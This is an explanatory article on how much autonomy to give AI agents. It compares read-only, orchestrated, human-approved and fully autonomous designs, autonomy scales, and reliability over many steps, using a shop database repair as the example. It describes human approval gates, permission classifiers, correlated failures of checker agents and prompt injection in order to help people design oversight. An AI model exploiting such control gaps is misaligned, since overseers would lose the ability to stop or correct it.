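# How much autonomy to give AI agents, from read-only monitoring to independent action

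## What does autonomy mean for an AI agent, and what are the four designs?

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. In the agents that companies are now adopting, the model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query, a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system) or a payment. Tools allow a model that could otherwise only answer questions to read and rewrite a company's files and spend its money, so developers and their customers have to decide how much of this the agent may do without human involvement. Their choices vary widely. Some agents only monitor and report, others ask for permission before they act, and a few work overnight on live systems without supervision.

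Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which LLMs direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so an agent that stops for approval at every step would barely qualify. Anthropic's is more useful for comparing designs because it depends only on what chooses the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses them as it goes.

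The loop itself is simple. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, break it into three steps: plan, act, observe. The model produces a next step. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns that output into an action and feeds the outcome back as new text, and the cycle repeats. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the failing tests in a program. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand, and a different error message would have led somewhere else. (Words like "plan" are shorthand. Reid and colleagues use them for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and imply nothing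 about understanding or intent.)

A model works from its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, file contents and tool results. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh window. The harness carries over only what it has saved to files and loads again, which is the user's standing instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes, whichever comes first. When the window fills up during a long session, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may drop detailed instructions from early on.

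### Capability, permission and autonomy

People often confuse capability, permission and autonomy when they talk about how powerful an agent is. Capability is how well it can do a task, regardless of what it is allowed to do. Permission is what its credentials and settings let it read or change. Autonomy is how much its designers intended it to operate without human involvement.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the source of a well-known five-level scale, uses two imaginary agents to distinguish autonomy from power. The first agent's only tool is a calculator, so it has hardly any power, but it is highly autonomous because it runs continuously in the background and does large numbers of sums unsupervised. The second has many tools, which make it powerful, but it has little autonomy because it stops to ask its user for feedback. *Separating Capability from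 Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that human organisations routinely make the same distinction when they require an employee who is fully able to do a job to get someone's approval first.

An agent's permissions also differ from its instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that could construct a valid order to a stockbroker but has no authority to place one. Telling such an agent in its prompt that it is only a researcher may steer its behaviour, but the prompt alone can't enforce a limit. The prompt is more text for the model to process, and the harness may drop the instruction when it summarises a long session. A database login without the right to delete does enforce a limit, because the database rejects any delete command the model issues.

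IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, crosses permission with autonomy in a grid. The example is a software engineering agent:

| | Few permissions | Many permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists folders, but needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
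| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result by itself |

People tend to overlook the bottom-left box, where the agent acts without anyone's approval but cannot change any files. The grid does not classify agents by capability, since the same model could be used in all four boxes.

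Authors use these terms differently. "Permission" here means roughly what IMDA calls "action-space" and Feng and colleagues call "agency", while Zheng and colleagues use "permission" for the amount of autonomy that an organisation allows.

### A full disk at night

This section compares the designs using one example. An online shop keeps its orders in a database, and one night the database is running out of disk space. According to *Disk Full Failure*, an older manual page for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, a full data disk does not corrupt data but might stop useful work, and the server may shut down if the disk that holds the log of recent changes fills up.

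The repair takes 20 steps. Most are checks (how much space is left, which folder is growing, whether last night's backup worked) or changes that are easy to reverse, but one deletes data.

That step is riskier than it sounds, because files that look like rubbish may be essential. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* record that the developers renamed two folders in version 10 because users had occasionally mistaken the contents for unimportant logs, deleted files by hand and permanently lost data. If a design relies on a person to catch bad deletions, that person could make the same mistake.

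### The four designs

A read-only agent can inspect systems and report on them but cannot change them. The agent decides where to look, and a person decides how to respond to the findings and makes any changes. Claude Code has a similar mode, called plan, in which the agent explores a program and proposes changes without editing the source files. Builders of a read-only agent can have it start each task with no memory, or they can store earlier readings so that it can compare tonight's figure with last week's. At the shop, the agent would notice the shrinking space, trace the cause and wake an engineer with a diagnosis, and the engineer would do the repair.

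When an orchestrator directs stateless workers, it splits the task into parts, gives each part to a worker with instructions, and checks or combines the results. The orchestrator may be a fixed program or itself an agent. Each worker decides how to do its part, uses the tools it has and returns a result, but only the orchestrator keeps anything worth remembering. Claude Code's subagents normally work this way. Each starts with a fresh context window and returns only a summary to the main agent. At the shop, one worker might find the growing files, another check the backups and a third draft the clean-up commands. Whether the system deletes anything before morning depends on its permissions and approvals, which this design does not specify.

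In human-verified automation, the agent proposes or prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands. IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. A Claude Code user can also list trusted commands in a settings file, and the agent then stops asking about them, even in later tasks. At the shop, the agent would work out the repair, prepare the exact deletion command and wake the engineer to approve or reject it.

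A fully autonomous agent plans and acts with tools without a person approving its steps. People set the goal and limits beforehand and may read the log afterwards. Something other than a person may still check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a permission classifier (an AI model that decides, before an action, whether the agent may carry it out) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. An agent that runs alone for long stretches may keep notes from one task to the next or start afresh. Nobody is there to remind it what went wrong last time, so any notes it keeps matter more, and so do the mistakes in them. At the shop, the agent would carry out all 20 steps, including the deletion, before the engineer found out the next morning.

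### Why the designs are not rungs of a ladder

The four designs describe different aspects of a system, so they don't form a single scale from least to most autonomous. "Read-only" describes what an agent is permitted to do. "Human-verified" and "fully autonomous" describe its autonomy, and they are alternatives for any given action. Orchestration describes how the work is divided and what each part remembers, so it can be combined with any of the other three.

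Zheng and colleagues describe two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil that illustrate this. They have much the same architecture, in which a supervising agent routes requests to specialised sub-agents, but different levels of autonomy. One system looks for gaps in drilling-sensor data, reads the job logs to find the cause and starts a repair job. It could pursue the goal "find and fix data gaps" from start to finish, but the company has a person approve consequential actions because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data that other systems use. The other system helps engineers who must get through about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can take back a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down the well. Neither is an orchestrated system that runs with no human approval, but Claude Code can be one when it hands work to subagents in auto mode.

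Dividing the work can also obscure how capable and how autonomous the whole system is. Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent in the sensor-data system as less capable than the full system, and argue that the assessment should cover the full system. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI agent, so by their definition a worker that consults its orchestrator at every turn has low autonomy, even if no person has looked at the job all night. But the shop's owner cares about whether a person was involved.

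### Reliability, value and control

Three yardsticks serve for comparing the designs. Reliability is whether an agent behaves consistently, withstands small changes, signals when it may fail and fails without severe harm. The four parts come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who drew them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and gave each a way of measuring it:

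- For consistency, they run the same task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every single time scores a perfect 1, which shows how far reliability is from capability.
- For robustness, they divide the success rate after a disturbance, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out, by the success rate before it, and cap the result at 1.
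- For predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)².
- For safety, they multiply the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, and subtract the product from 1.

They keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. The shop's one deletion among 20 steps is that kind of risk. They also leave out deliberate attacks, so prompt injection falls under control instead. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions.

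Value is the work done minus the people's time and computing it takes. At the shop, that means the orders saved overnight, less the engineer's lost sleep and the bill for running the model. Delay also reduces value. If the disk fills in half an hour and the engineer takes an hour to answer the phone, the repair the agent prepared is worth very little. A short script that clears temporary files every evening might have been more valuable than any of the four designs. Anthropic notes that agents often perform better but are slower and cost more, and advises developers to look for the simplest solution first, which may not involve an agent.

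Control is the ability to prevent, notice, stop and undo what an agent does. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the harm. An agent can offer good control of one kind and poor control of another. A Claude Code user can press a key to cancel the agent's current action, and can rewind its file edits because the harness takes a snapshot of each file before the agent changes it. Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems, such as databases. If the shop's agent deletes the wrong files, pressing the stop key a second later will not restore them, and the shop can recover them only from a working backup made earlier.

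## How do the published scales of autonomy differ?

Researchers have rated autonomy on numbered scales for almost fifty years. Most of the recent scales stop at 5, but they measure different things. Depending on the scale, a higher number means that a person does less, that the software can do more, or that its owners have agreed to let it do more.

### Undersea robots and self-driving cars

The scales began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which set out ten ways for a human operator and a computer to share control of a remote-controlled underwater vehicle. The best-known wording of the list comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in their paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and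 a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in what the person learns afterwards. A level 7 system always reports what it did, while a level 10 system ignores the person.

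Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody answers, though a vendor could truthfully advertise both as having a human in the loop. If the shop's engineer sleeps through the alert, a level 5 agent leaves the files alone and the disk may fill up, while a level 6 agent deletes them when the time to object runs out.

The ten levels mainly cover choosing an action and carrying it out. Computers also take over earlier parts of a job, so Parasuraman and colleagues rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can be at a high level in one function and a low level in another. For example, the shop's read-only monitor is highly automated in gathering and analysing disk readings but not automated in acting. If it recommends a repair, it is also partly automated in deciding.

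SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the six levels that carmakers use for self-driving cars. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a person drives at levels 0 to 2, with increasing help. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a level 5 car needs none in all conditions, so these two levels differ only in where the car can drive itself. By analogy, an agent that clears full disks unaided but hands every other fault to the engineer would be at level 4.

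### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define each level by what the user does while the agent works. The "observer" at the top of their scale is the human, not the software. At the shop, the five levels might look like this:

| Level | User's role | The repair at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Operator | The engineer plans the repair and calls on the agent for small jobs, such as listing the largest folders |
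| **L2** | Collaborator | The engineer and the agent share out the 20 steps, and the engineer can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| **L3** | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the engineer for advice, such as which old exports the accountants still need. The engineer can request changes but may have no way to take over |
| **L4** | Approver | The agent wakes the engineer only if it is stuck, needs a password or reaches the deletion |
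| **L5** | Observer | The agent does all 20 steps. The engineer can read the log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot steer |

In June 2025 Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's browser agent Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their L5 examples were research projects, such as Voyager, which plays Minecraft.

Human-verified automation spans more than one of these levels. At L1 the user must approve whatever the agent suggests, and at L4 only the consequential actions, so the engineer could be asked for approval many times a night or only once. Feng and colleagues worry that L4 users will start to approve actions without reviewing them. A fully autonomous agent can be below L5, because many agents that run without approvals still let a person interrupt and redirect them, whereas L5 leaves the user only an off switch.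 Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except for agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent's actions cannot affect outside systems) and for work so complex that a user's involvement would add mistakes.

Feng and colleagues also argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and don't have to raise it whenever the model improves. In a thought experiment, they describe five versions of a research agent with the same model, tools and computer. Each gets the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L2 the user analyzes the data and delegates the reading. At L5 the agent delivers a finished report, including figures. The argument works better for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask. Removing the approvals from a weak agent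 does make it more autonomous, but then nobody is watching when it fails. When Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can work alone, they mean only on simple, well-defined tasks.

### Certificates and assisted evaluations

If developers choose the level, outsiders need a way to check it, so Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. An independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would run its own private tests and issue a digital certificate stating the agent's maximum level. Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard for people to steer or debug.

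Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the agent would need a new certificate, although a minor update might get a quicker review. Agents change often, so this would require a lot of checking. Many products also let users change the autonomy level. A Claude Code user can switch from manual to auto mode, so a certificate stating the maximum level would describe auto mode, and a reader couldn't tell from it how closely a particular user was supervising the agent.

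An agent at a lower autonomy level is not necessarily safer. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so only after a user gives one simple approval. They point out that the two pose similar risks, even though a safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the L4 agent as safer.

They suggest an "assisted evaluation" to find the least human help an agent needs to pass a threshold. The tester picks a set of tasks and a success rate *T*. The agent first tries the tasks alone and is at L5 if it reaches *T*. If it falls short, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, gives it approvals and rejections, as at L4. If that isn't enough, the user also offers advice and preferences, as at L3, and so on down the scale. Finding an L1 agent takes five rounds, so the tester can save money by starting at the expected level.

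The agent's level depends heavily on *T*. Suppose the shop's agent completes 85% of practice repairs alone and 97% when an engineer approves or rejects its deletions. The same agent is at L5 if *T* is 80% and at L4 if *T* is 95%.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement the developers intended, but an assisted evaluation measures how much the agent needs. A better model could raise an agent's result even if the developers left every approval rule unchanged, so the test partly measures capability, which the scale was supposed to leave out. The shop's owner would probably still want the result, because the owner needs to know how much of the engineer's time a successful repair takes, and most benchmarks report only how often an agent succeeds alone.

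### Scales built on other criteria

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) ties autonomy to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. Its six levels are no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. More capable models "unlock" the higher levels, but designers can still choose a lower one. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive may need a car that can't. The "consultant" in this scale is the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human user.

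Forecasts about capability can also date quickly. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked, and thought they would probably need AGI at one of the top two of five performance levels. People evidently began using such assistants without waiting for AGI. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released one as a weekend project in November 2025. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that by the following April, under the name OpenClaw, it had more than 360,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

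Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system four separate scores: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, both score 3 for autonomy when Claude has tools for operating a computer. But AlphaGo can change only the position on a Go board and scores 1 for both efficacy and generality, while Claude scores 3 for both. Someone who saw only their autonomy scores would have no reason to supervise them differently.

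In ExxonMobil's framework, Zheng and colleagues rate what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. The permitted level cannot exceed the capability level. At A1 an agent does one small job when someone calls it, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts, but either a person must approve the action or there must be a way to reverse it or limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and constraints but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies. The sensor-data system is rated C4 but is allowed only A3, and the engineering adviser is rated C3 and allowed A2.

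The software engineer Addy Osmani objects to single scales for a different reason. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), he argues that people confuse how far one agent may go by itself with how many agents they can coordinate, and he proposes a separate axis for each. An engineer might run a dozen coding agents that all stop for approval, or leave a single agent to work towards a goal all night. But Osmani then gives a single list of six levels, with a single agent pursuing a goal at level 3 and parallel agents at level 4. The two axes are more useful than this list, which would rank the engineer with a dozen agents waiting for approval above the one whose agent works alone all night.

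Scales also differ in how asking for help affects an agent's level. Feng and colleagues place an agent that consults its user at L3 and one that never does at L5. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale by Mirsky (2025), on which an agent can't rise above level 2 unless it recognises when a task is beyond it and hands control to a person. The agents described in the paper could send email, run shell commands and manage files by themselves, but they appeared to be only at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. Mirsky's scale is closer to a measure of an agent's readiness for independence, while Feng and colleagues' is closer to a measure of how much independence it has.

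### The same agent on different scales

Placing the same two agents from the shop on several scales is a fair way to compare the scales. One is a read-only monitor that watches the disk all night. The other carries out the whole repair, including the deletion. Suppose the engineer can read either agent's log and switch it off, but can do nothing else until morning.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers of risk. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether people can reverse the agent's actions and how many people a failure would affect, and also records the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, and so does a level of L5. The placements below follow from the published definitions, except for the repair agent's efficacy score,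 which is an estimate based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

| Scale | What a higher level means | Read-only monitor | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Less involvement by the user | L5 | L5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | More authority for the agent | A2 | A4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | More power to change things | 0 | About 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | More risk | High | High |

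The two agents tie on Feng and colleagues' scale because the engineer is equally absent in both cases. This result is correct by the scale's definition, but it is a poor guide to which agent could lose the shop's orders. The tie in the last row is more of a problem because Liu and colleagues set out to measure risk. Their rule sensibly prevents one serious danger from being averaged away, but it also puts an agent that can only read in the same tier as one that deletes files.

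The monitor's score of 0 for efficacy is probably too low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give 0 to any system that can only observe, but they give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 because its answers influence what people think and decide, even though it could not act online either. The monitor's diagnosis would influence the engineer in the same way, and she might delete the wrong folder if the diagnosis was mistaken.

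None of the four rows determines whether anyone could get the files back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels for regulated industries, says the autonomy design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. Approving a deletion, for example, doesn't make it any less permanent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has its own six levels for AI systems that do research, also recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability, risk and the number of agents involved.

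Orchestrated systems are harder to place, since Feng and colleagues may treat the orchestrator as the user of each worker agent, while Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system. Liu and colleagues give a team the highest risk tier of any of its members. This rule covers a dangerous agent that acts through several harmless ones. It could miss a danger that arises only from the combination, unless the assessor also counts the orchestrator as a member and scores its control over the others. Osmani's second axis does record that there is a team.

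Li and colleagues add the most axes. They classify agent platforms on six, including autonomy, security, tools and where the software runs. All eight platforms they examined had different profiles, but that is easy to achieve with six axes and so few platforms. They also put OpenClaw at up to level 4 on a five-level autonomy scale from Interface, a European think tank, while Zheng and colleagues mention that some people might consider it close to C5, their highest level of capability. Both ratings can be right, because the first is for how independently OpenClaw operates and the second is for how much it can do.

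### What the AI Agent Index found

Even a single scale can give one product several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied Feng and colleagues' scale to 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, ranged from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for office work, was at L1 to L3 while a customer set up an agent and at L5 once a change in the data could trigger that agent automatically. Agents that operate a web browser were often at L4 or L5.

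The scale also leaves room for judgement. Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research at L3, while the Index, which Feng also co-wrote, gives L3 to L5 for the "deep research" function in chat products. Level numbers don't match across scales either. Staufer and colleagues treated level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' L2 when deciding which products to include. They also required every agent to have write access to a computer, so the Index contains no purely read-only agents.

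The team worked from public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. Its ratings therefore depend on what developers disclose, which is often very little. Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own published system card, a formal document about an agent's safety and evaluations. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two, but the main findings and summary give four.) The team found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and fewer than a quarter of the companies replied when the team asked for corrections.

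A system card for the underlying model can't replace a safety evaluation of the agent, because the approval rules, tools and memory that determine an agent's autonomy are in the software around the model. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release about the Index, counts 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four of which had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet browser, at L4 to L5, was among the most autonomous products in the Index, but Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing for it.

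## Why does reliability fall as an agent takes more steps unchecked?

Giving an agent more autonomy usually means letting it take more steps before anyone looks at its work. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, and later steps build on the mistake if nobody corrects it. An agent can therefore be very good at single steps and still fail often at long jobs.

### How small error rates add up

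Suppose each step of a job succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody repairs any errors. The job succeeds only if all *n* steps do, so its chance of success is *p*ⁿ. At the shop, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete the 20-step repair on only about 67% of nights. To reach 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

If a check after every step catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors, each step leaves an uncorrected error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), and the job succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ. When *c* is 0.8, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the repair succeeds about 92% of the time.

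| Success rate per step | 20 steps, no check | 20 steps, 80% of errors corrected | 100 steps, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **98%** | 67% | 92% | 13% |
| **99%** | 82% | 96% | 37% |
| **99.9%** | 98% | 99.6% | 90% |

If an engineer's check catches 80% of the agent's errors, it improves reliability as much as switching to an agent that makes a fifth as many. But that rate is assumed, and a tired engineer might catch far fewer.

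She may not need to check every step. If she reviewed only the finished job and could fix 80% of the failed repairs, the shop would have a good repair on 93% of nights, slightly more than with 20 separate checks. In practice, she would probably find it harder to spot one error among 20 steps than to judge a single step. The bigger problem is that a review at the end comes too late to prevent the deletion.

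A single check just before the deletion raises the chance of a flawless repair only from 67% to 68%, but it cuts the chance of a botched deletion from 2% to 0.4%. Someone who measured only how often the agent completes the job would see almost no benefit from this check.

### Where the formula goes wrong

In practice, errors tend to occur together. If at step 3 the agent misreads which folder is growing, many of the later steps may be wrong for the same reason. *p*ⁿ can therefore underestimate the chance that the whole job succeeds. In an extreme case, the agent misunderstands the whole job on 2% of nights and does everything perfectly on the others. Each step then has a 98% success rate, and so does the 20-step job.

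Correlated errors between an agent and its checker are more worrying. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so engineers can't simply multiply their separate reliabilities. If the shop uses a second copy of the agent to review the deletion command, the copy may well share the misunderstanding that produced the command. It could catch a much larger share of practice errors than of the errors the agent really makes.

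Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, because the loop feeds the result of each action back to the model. A coding agent that breaks a test sees the test fail and can try again. Rabanser and colleagues found some evidence of how well this works by making tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, then comparing each agent's success rate with its normal one. On the Princeton team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 92% of their normal success rate. They would have kept at most 80% if every fault had ruined the task. However, those faults were easy to notice. A command that deletes the wrong folder may run without any error message, which gives the agent no reason to go back.

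The formula also gives every failure the same weight. A wrong reading of the disk space might waste a minute, while a wrong deletion could lose the shop a day's orders. And if the agent realises at step 14 that it doesn't know which backups are current, it may stop and wake the engineer. The formula counts this as a failure, but Pan and colleagues argue that an agent should get credit for handing a case to a person when its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. An agent that often stops may be of little use to the shop, but it is less dangerous than one with the same completion rate that carries on when it is unsure.

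Despite these flaws, *p*ⁿ is useful for a rough estimate, and it applies most directly when an agent repeats a job. If the nights are independent, an agent that does the repair correctly 98% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

### What a time horizon measures

Counting steps is awkward because one agent might write a program in a single action and another in fifty. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

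METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes an average of the times of those who succeed, and uses expert estimates where it lacks good measurements. An agent then attempts each task several times (currently six), and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the scores:

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *s* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means success falls faster each time the task doubles in length. When *s* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *s* is 80%.

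METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whereas the shop's engineer knows her own database, so a repair that would take METR's contractors three hours might take her one.

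Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

The growth is better established than any one figure. When METR (2026) released an earlier set of tasks that January, it acknowledged that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours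 were unreliable on those tasks, and the November update added longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a user of the forum LessWrong, found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

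### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is far too low for a repair that nobody supervises, so the shop's owner needs to know what a 27-hour horizon implies at higher rates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length *h*, much as a radioactive sample decays. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

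*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps and with the same assumption that nothing repairs an error. Solving for *t* gives the longest task that an agent can do at a success rate *s*, which is *h* × log₂(1/*s*). For a 27-hour horizon:

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
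| **50%** | 100% | 27 hours |
| **80%** | 32% | 8.7 hours |
| **90%** | 15% | 4.1 hours |
| **99%** | 1.5% | 23 minutes |

If the half-life model is right, an agent that can do 27 hours of skilled work half the time can do only 23 minutes of it 99% of the time. Going from 23 minutes to 27 hours takes about six doublings. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% reliability in about 22 months on tasks they now complete half the time. This forecast assumes that both the pace and the half-life model hold.

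The available measurements suggest that the half-life model overestimates horizons at high success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's figures for GPT-5, which put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The half-life model predicts about 44 minutes at 80%. If the curve for today's best model had the same shape as GPT-5's, its 27-hour horizon at 50% would fall to about 5 hours at 80% and about 6 minutes at 99%.

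The 99% figure is little more than a guess in either case. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar.

### Some tasks are harder than others of the same length

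The model's main weakness is that it measures difficulty only by task length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, it would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64.

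Cotra describes a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably. METR estimated that each of these tasks would take people more than eight hours.

These differences help explain why GPT-5's measured horizon at 80% is shorter than the half-life model predicts. If some short tasks are too hard for an agent, its success rate drops early, and if it finds some long tasks easy, the rate then falls more slowly. Mixing hard and easy tasks therefore produces a flatter curve than the half-life model predicts, even if that model describes each type of task perfectly.

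Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on its human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a constant failure rate, a 30-minute task should have 15 times as many opportunities for failure as a 2-minute task. The half-life model's 99% horizon of 23 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, so the shop's owner can infer very little about difficulty from an extra ten minutes of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

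The shop's repair may be among the tasks that an agent gets right every time, and the owner can test this by running it repeatedly on a copy of the database. Twenty practice runs of the actual repair would be more informative than a time horizon. They couldn't establish a 99% success rate, though, because an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

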